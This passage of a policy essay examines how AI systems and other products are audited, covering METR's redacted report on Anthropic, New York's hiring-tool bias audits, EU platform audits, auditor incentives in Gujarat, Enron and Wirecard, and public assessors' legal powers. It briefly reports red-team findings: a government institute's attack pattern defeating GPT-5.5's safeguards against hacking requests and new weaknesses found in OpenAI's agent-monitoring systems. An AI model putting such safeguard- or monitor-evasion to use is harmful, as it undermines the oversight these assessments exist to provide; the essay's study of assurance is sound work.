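Anthropic says that publishing the commercially sensitive parts of the full METR report could help other developers, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an official who would keep them secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee in Britain's House of Commons, has made this argument to the company. Anthropic declined his request for the full report on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for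 a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the company agreeing to share it.

A committee of politicians with no expertise in machine learning could compare the full and redacted versions and tell the public whether the redacted one gave a fair impression. Deciding whether the hidden data support the figure of 80 per cent is harder, and would take specialists with time to redo the analysis. A regulator could employ them, or a second assessor could study the same evidence and say whether she reached the same conclusion. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so it would be sensible to keep the group small and show them the evidence on site.

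OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce uses a board instead. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This should make it harder for managers to hide a bad result, and the committee would learn about problems in internal models that Transluce can't mention in public. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. Unless it tells the public what it read and how it responded, outsiders will have to trust the committee as well as OpenAI.

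Redactions could also expire. OpenAI's 2025 contract for outside testers ended most confidentiality duties after two years, and training details from 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor by the end of 2028. Publishing METR's evidence then would be too late to influence decisions about today's models, but it would let other researchers check how good METR's judgement had been, and so how far to trust the next report with redacted evidence.

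## Do audit duties, standards and certificates produce good assurance?

The frontier developers that opened their systems to assessors in 2026 did so largely by choice, on terms they had negotiated. Some governments require audits of other kinds of AI, and older industries have used inspectors and certificates for decades. Few of these schemes have worked as well as their designers hoped.

### What New York's bias audit measures

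New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

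The audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

*Impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8*

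The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. One of the invented firms in the bank example used this rule as a pass mark. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

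For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. This can be misleading if the employer's cut-off is much higher. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 people in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 7% and 3%. The impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, but the law requires only the ratio at the median.

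### Why so few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

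The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

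The law was only a few months old, and most employers in the sample were ones that hire Cornell graduates. But a much longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had a similar result. Over about 18 months, they found audits for roughly 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law.

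Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a lawsuit from rejected applicants could cost far more. A published audit with low ratios would help those applicants make their case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although they could not establish why.

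The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In the 2023 sample, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because that study's 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. A small number of low ratios could therefore have left most of those reports with at least one.

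Many of the audits left out basic information or departed from the law's own formula.

| Problem | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Auditor not named | 3.4% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the formula divides by the highest rate. The auditors had disagreed about which groups were eligible as the comparison group. A formula in a regulation can evidently look complete and still allow several answers.

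Unknown race or sex is a bigger problem, because the auditor leaves those applicants out of the calculation. If the tool selected *s* of the *a* women it knew about, and another *x* applicants didn't state their sex, the most extreme possibilities are that all *x* were women and the tool rejected them all, or that it selected them all:

*s / (a + x) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)*

In the example above, suppose that 20 more applicants had left the question blank. The women's rate could be from 40/120 to 60/120. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1, so the true ratio could be well below or above the published figure of 0.8.

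When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would drop to 28 per cent.

Some audits contained little information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. About 16 per cent of reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the applicants' scores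 came from a random number generator, which isn't biased against anyone, so the result provides no information about the tool.

Readers could easily miss these weaknesses. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards even when the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### How the auditors saw their work

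Some of these findings come from interviews in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The researchers spoke to 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023.

Difficulty getting data was a common complaint. The law puts duties on employers, but the software vendors usually hold the data, and some were reluctant to release it. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit required. The vendor in the bank example also held the data, and making the audit compulsory for the bank would not have changed that.

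When data on race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from applicants' names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client with no record of its applicants' sex assumed an even split because the American population is about half male and half female. The city also gave little guidance on which applicants to include. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could pick rows of data "that would give stellar results".

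The law required auditors to be independent but did not specify what they should know. Interviewees cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Some sold advice along with the audit, while others thought an independent auditor should never do so. In some early cases, an employer had one of its own departments audit another and described this as an independent audit.

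The auditors interviewed also saw benefits. Some clients described how their AI system worked in a single document for the first time, and staff outside the technical team began to feel entitled to a say in it. A few clients that had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. The auditors were describing their own usefulness, but their accounts are plausible. Even so, *Auditing Work* concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of audits.

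### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city relied on complaints, but that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

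City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The city had written a workbook for such reviews and had technical experts in another department, but used neither.

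The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the city's own hotline had misdirected many complaints. The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Stricter enforcement could bring their firm both more work and more scrutiny.

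Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include decisions made by algorithms.

New York's experience with Local Law 144 is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether an audit duty applies to them and then waiting for complaints. It is weaker evidence about compulsory audits in general. A different law could require every employer that uses automated hiring tools to register them and file the audits in a public database, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable record of which employers use the tools or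 how applicants fared before it took effect.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers harms such as illegal content online, gives companies much less room to avoid an audit. The European Commission designates the largest platforms and search engines by name, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. According to Cen and Alur's *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, an auditor may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services in the year before or after the audit. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

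The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of them. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors under New York's law.

The auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to explain how it will fix the problem or why it won't follow the auditor's recommendations. New York has no such requirement after a bad result.

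The wording is less informative than it looks because some of the duties are vague. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has published a list of its advertisements, but will find it much harder to judge whether the platform's measures against risks to elections are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the law requires. Before the audit, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If the auditor has no better ones, the audit may end up checking that the platform met a target it set for itself.

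An auditor may also leave a question unanswered if she explains why. In the first round, some auditors did this for duties that the Commission was already investigating. This left readers without an outside opinion on the duties most in doubt, though an auditor may understandably not want to contradict a regulator with stronger powers to obtain evidence. Frontier AI auditors could face the same choice now that the Commission can investigate developers of general-purpose models.

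### Trials with volunteers

Singapore tried a more cooperative approach. In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, set up by the government, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested systems that were in use or close to it, in settings such as hospitals and banks.

The testers found that general benchmarks helped little because the risks depended on each system's purpose. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so the partners had to write their own. Checking only the final answer was often not enough. If a system looks up documents, picks out passages and writes a summary, a tester who sees each step can find where an error came from. Many testers used another AI model to grade the answers. This was quick, but people had to check that the grades made sense.

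These lessons are useful to anyone designing an audit, and they support giving testers more than black-box access in ordinary commercial work. But nobody had planted faults for the testers to find, so the pilot can't show how many problems they missed. It also can't show how they would have coped with a vendor like the bank's, because the organisations were volunteers that wanted to learn.

A smaller American trial has similar limits. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that covers how an organisation built a system and how the system performs. It includes questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, a scale for rating each stage of development, and a report template. The researchers used it on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and another that helps a government agency allocate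 housing assistance. They also asked six experienced practitioners for their views.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the procedure was usable in both places and found problems specific to each system. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the procedure also carried it out, and they had no other method to compare it with. They also assume that organisations with good processes tend to build better systems, and acknowledge that testing this would take long-term studies across many fields. Every management-system certificate, including one for ISO/IEC 42001, relies on much the same assumption.

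### Flawed tools and unfinished methods

Even a willing auditor can choose a bad method. *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 World Privacy Forum report, looked at 18 AI governance tools, most of them guides, frameworks or software from governments and international organisations, and found problematic metrics in seven (38 per cent). With so few tools in the sample, one more or fewer with problematic metrics would have changed the percentage by almost six points.

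The Forum objected to careless use of the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. Some tools had turned the four-fifths rule into an automatic test of fairness and exported it to countries with different laws. SHAP and LIME are popular techniques for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's decision, but researchers have shown that both can give misleading explanations. The Forum's review is a good warning that official approval doesn't make a metric suitable, though the Forum did not measure how many audits had gone wrong because of this misuse.

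Academic research offers auditors few finished methods, at least for checking how the parts of an AI system work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed 58 documents, selected from 4,259, and found mostly proposals and few defined auditors. The documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 qualities to assess. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certificate.

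Nearly three quarters of the audits relied on people inside the organisation, probably because outsiders couldn't get the data. Some papers were presented as assessments of a whole system but covered only the accuracy of its model. For the bank's CV tool, this would mean testing the language model but not the software that turns its output into a shortlist.

The review searched mainly academic databases up to November 2024, so it would have missed most commercial practice and all later work. It still helps explain why standards writers have had so little tested material to work from.

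### Breast implants and the limits of a quality certificate

The worst failure of a European notified body involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. It visited the factory several times, but it announced the visits and PIP hid the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

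In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law in force at the time had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. PIP's purchasing records would have shown that the company bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

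The EU tightened its rules on notified bodies for medical devices. These bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples, and teams from several countries help to vet the bodies. As a result of the reforms, fewer bodies qualified and manufacturers had to queue. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared shortages. The high-risk rules in the AI Act have been delayed in a similar way.

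The main lesson, which also applies to AI, is that a certifier can't be expected to catch a company that cheats if it gives notice and looks only at what the company shows it. Comparing independent records could also help. An auditor might check a developer's list of training runs against its electricity bills, much as an inspector could have compared PIP's silicone purchases with its sales. Sampling works less well for AI because a developer can switch a model or a filter in seconds, whereas an implant taken from the shelf on a surprise visit is physical evidence of what patients receive.

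### Whether inspecting auditors improved company accounts

Evidence on the PCAOB, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, is more encouraging. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that let PCAOB inspectors visit local audit firms with auditors in countries that did not, such as China. Auditors who were open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

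Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised audit firms' checks on their clients' financial controls, the firms became more likely to issue negative opinions on the controls of clients whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. This suggests that the firms improved their judgement rather than just becoming more negative about all clients.

Inspecting auditors has not made poor audits rare. In 2023, two decades after the PCAOB began work, its inspectors found that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

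This is the best evidence that a PCAOB for AI could be worthwhile, but accounting has advantages that AI lacks. Inspectors can judge audits against detailed accounting and auditing standards, and have thousands to choose from each year. Researchers can also use later bankruptcies and corrected accounts to see which auditors were right. Frontier AI has a few dozen assessments at most, and waiting for a catastrophic failure to show that one was wrong would be too dangerous. Hiring tools are better suited to this kind of inspection, because many employers use similar products and an inspector could recalculate the impact ratios from the auditor's files.

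### Security certificates that arrived too late

Slow certification was a lasting problem for the Common Criteria security scheme. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 but didn't receive a certificate for it until October 2002, a year after releasing the next version, Windows XP. The certificate covered a specific version and configuration of Windows 2000, in which Microsoft continued to find and fix security flaws.

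An AI developer may replace its leading model several times before an evaluation like that is complete. Even the average of six months to a year quoted in the UK roadmap would be too slow for many models, though it might suit a hiring tool that changes little.

The American branch of the scheme responded by moving from long evaluations built around each vendor's own security claims to a fixed set of requirements and tests for each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones, with a target of about six months. An AI equivalent might set out the tests for a CV-screening tool, the minimum number of applicants and the changes that would require a new test. Nobody has yet worked out how to write such a short list for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

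## Who should choose, pay and direct the assessor?

PIP chose and paid the notified body that missed its fraud. New York's employers, the EU's largest platforms and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their auditors. Under this auditee-pays model, the assessor's customer is the organisation being assessed, which creates a conflict of interest. The bank in the invented example avoided this by hiring the assessor itself. But a vendor with many customers would probably tire of undergoing a separate audit for each one, and would commission a single audit itself to show them all.

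### How honest assessors can produce lenient results

Suppose the vendor's CV tool is a borderline case that half of all competent firms would pass, so a firm picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of passing it. If the vendor instead talks to four firms before hiring one, it may be able to guess from their questions and past reports how each would judge the tool. The chance that at least one of the four would pass it is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5^4), so the vendor can almost always get the result it wants even though every firm gives its honest opinion.

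Once a vendor has hired a firm, the hope of repeat business gives the firm a reason to be lenient. A firm that charges £60,000 a year could lose £300,000 over five years if it upsets the vendor, plus any income it hoped to earn from advice. The auditor can favour the vendor without lying. She can accept its explanation for a gap without asking for the data, or report a failure as a "recommendation". Her manager can decide that the extra week of testing she wants isn't worth the cost. Each decision is defensible, so a reader of the report would struggle to see that they all favoured the vendor.

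An assessor who takes no fee may still need the company to invite her back. METR stands by the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with developers was one reason it let them leave the pilot silently, and that this reliance affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety, although many customers and politicians would want them.

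### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on the auditee-pays model comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had to have an outside auditor measure its pollution and report to the state regulator, which could close plants that broke the limits. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor directly and could dismiss it after a year, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*.

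Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. The sample was 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

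- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency visited a random sample of the plants again and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate readings.

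J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that the researchers measured the accuracy of auditors' readings by comparing them with independent readings taken with the same technology and procedures.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent readings showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors' readings tended to cluster just under the limit, and in some cases the auditors had apparently taken no measurements.

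Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so incentives explain the difference better than skill or character does. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

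The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, and the central pool removed the threat of losing the fee. But the repeat visits might have been enough to make auditors report honestly even if the plants had kept paying them. The bonus started a year after the other changes, but its effect can't be isolated either, because by then auditors had also had a year's experience of the repeat visits. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package might get none of the benefit. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

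Pollution is also easier to check than AI. A second inspector can use the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. For a frontier model, a second team would need the same version of the model and the same access, and two honest teams might still disagree. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to award when nobody knows the right answer. A regulator could address this by occasionally giving assessors a model with a planted fault, as researchers have done in experiments, and paying them for finding it.

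Gujarat's plants had a reason to cut pollution once the audit reports were accurate, because the regulator could punish them. An AI developer that volunteers for assessment may face no penalty for a bad report beyond embarrassment.

### What Enron and Wirecard add

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits until it collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from it in 2000, slightly more than half of it for non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from any role in overseeing the account. Bass was evidently competent and honest, but Andersen let the client influence whether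 he could continue overseeing its account.

A client can have undue influence over its auditor even if it provides little of the audit firm's revenue. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the biggest client of the Houston office that audited it, and the partners there had far more to lose than the firm as a whole. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consultancy to companies they audit. It also made independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor, though the company still pays.

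Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For three years, EY confirmed money supposedly held in Singapore using documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the bank directly. EY may have done this because it wanted to keep the client, but it may also have been careless, and having someone else pay the auditor would not have prevented carelessness.

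The Wirecard case is also a reason not to assume that public assessors are better. KPMG was working for Wirecard's supervisory board, at the company's expense, when it reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of Wirecard's profit. The German financial regulator, by contrast, had temporarily banned traders from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who wrote about the fraud.

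Both companies are famous because their auditors failed, so they can't show how often the auditee-pays model leads to bad audits. But they illustrate how this can happen inside a large audit firm with professional exams, detailed standards and a reputation to protect.

### Developers that pay for their own evaluation

AI companies have started to set up the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work.

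Anthropic is funding the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No such funding exists yet. The evaluator, Accenture, is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe could embarrass Accenture as well as its client. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

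A better test of independence than Accenture's size would be how much of Faculty's income, and of its managers' bonuses, depends on the contract. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, the money would amount to roughly 0.3 per cent of revenue a year. But Enron made up a similarly small share of Andersen's revenue, so a small share does not guarantee independence.

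Illinois law now requires some AI developers to pay for their own audits. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that SB 315 requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028 and publish summaries. The law's supporters include AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded. Brundage and colleagues had called for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. AVERI's support is still understandable, since without the bill Illinois would probably have had no compulsory audit.

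### The dispute over METR

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies, and it says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies either. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice. But it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers.

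In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) unequivocally concludes that it is not. The essay makes several separate objections, some much stronger than others.

Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety, which gets most of its funds from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient supported the organisation from which METR split off, and funded a RAND programme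 that recently gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

Gyges adds that the free tokens are worth a lot of money, even if METR would never resell them. METR had about 35 employees, too few to keep track of a company with thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

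*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve members share funders and staff. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's minimum conditions. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether she recently left one or has a job offer from one. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

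One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this in its report, but because of this gap it could still answer "No" to the checklist's question. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work because of it. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

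METR's defenders can reply that an organisation that only wanted to please developers would have had little reason to publicise their shortcomings. In May, METR publicly criticised the evidence in a risk report from Anthropic, and in November it suggested that the company's wording about its speed of research could have been more informative. METR's *Updates* also describe a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

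Some of the objections also look overstated. In August, a month before Gyges's essay appeared, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should help it hire and makes it harder for any single funder to control it. The social ties exist partly because few people can do the work, and most of them have studied or worked together. METR has also said in the past that it did not claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight, and the comparison with bank supervisors came from Amodei.

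The record is limited evidence, though, because readers can't see the criticisms METR softened or dropped, and METR has admitted to dropping some. It would be reasonable to trust METR's findings more than a developer's own and still reject the idea that it can hold a developer to account, because METR has no power to compel anything.

Two of the problems look fairly cheap to fix. Developers have to give evaluators free use of a model for testing, much as a restaurant gives an inspector access to its kitchen. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which amounts to a subsidy. With $71 million, it could probably pay for at least some of those tokens. It could also hire an accounting firm, as Gyges suggests, to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

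### The case for public assessors with legal powers

Enforcement of the EU's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the AI Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or by other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

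An assessor with these powers avoids the pressures described above because the developer doesn't choose her, pay her or decide whether she may come back. She can also compare companies without worrying that one of them will withdraw. The powers have been in force for only four months, so there is little evidence yet about how well compulsory testing works.

The British and American government institutes rely on developers' consent. For example, in April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find an attack pattern that defeated the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model to the public, even though the institute had been unable to test the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

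The fix may well have worked, and OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious attacks they had verified. But the institute had no right to insist on another test or to delay the release. The institute's testers were public employees with no fee at stake, but this financial independence did little good because OpenAI controlled both their access and the timetable.

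### What public assessors might get wrong

A common objection is that governments can't hire good enough people, and pay is an obstacle. In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco with salaries over $300,000, before shares. But the GPT-5.5 case suggests that at least one government has found capable people, perhaps because some will accept lower pay to work in public service. It is less clear whether every regulator could do the same, or whether the British institute could keep its staff if it grew tenfold.

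Speed is a harder problem because a regulator may have to state its legal grounds, give the company time to respond and defend its decision in court. These steps protect companies from arbitrary demands, but a developer might release another model before the regulator completes them. Voluntary testers can start as soon as the company gives them access. A regulator that wanted both speed and legal force could ask for voluntary access first and use its formal powers only if the company refused.

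Public assessors also give sensitive knowledge to a government that may have other uses for it. In April 2026, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the National Security Agency reportedly used one of its models. A government in that position could be tempted to use a safety test as leverage in a contract dispute, or to learn how to exploit a model's dangerous abilities itself. Politics can affect the assessors too. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department had picked a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to run the American institute, then reversed the decision while he was joining.

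These dangers are a good argument for publishing officials' findings, letting companies appeal and limiting what officials may do with what they learn. They are a weaker argument for leaving developers in charge, because developers' interests also differ from the public's. Countries could reduce the danger of a single powerful assessor by recognising one another's tests while keeping the right to repeat them.

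### Designs between private and public assessment

A government can separate the choice of assessor, the payment and the instructions without employing the assessor itself.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | An independent body or regulator | All companies in the industry, through a compulsory fee | The PCAOB, which depends mainly on fees from listed companies |
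| Random assignment | A lottery among approved assessors | A central pool | Gujarat's experiment |
| Cooling-off period | The company, from people without recent ties to it | The company | American limits on auditors who join their clients |
| Expert report for a regulator | The regulator, or the company with the regulator's approval | The company | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms |

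Frontier developers could afford a levy. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. Deciding who controls the pool is harder. If developers voted on how to spend it, no single company could punish an assessor, but they would share an interest in lenient assessors. If politicians set the levy each year, the industry could lobby them to cut it.

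Random assignment prevents a company from choosing its own assessor, even the one who knows most about its systems. To avoid assigning a specialist in biological weapons to test a hiring tool, the organiser would need to draw from a separate list for each type of work. It would also need to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

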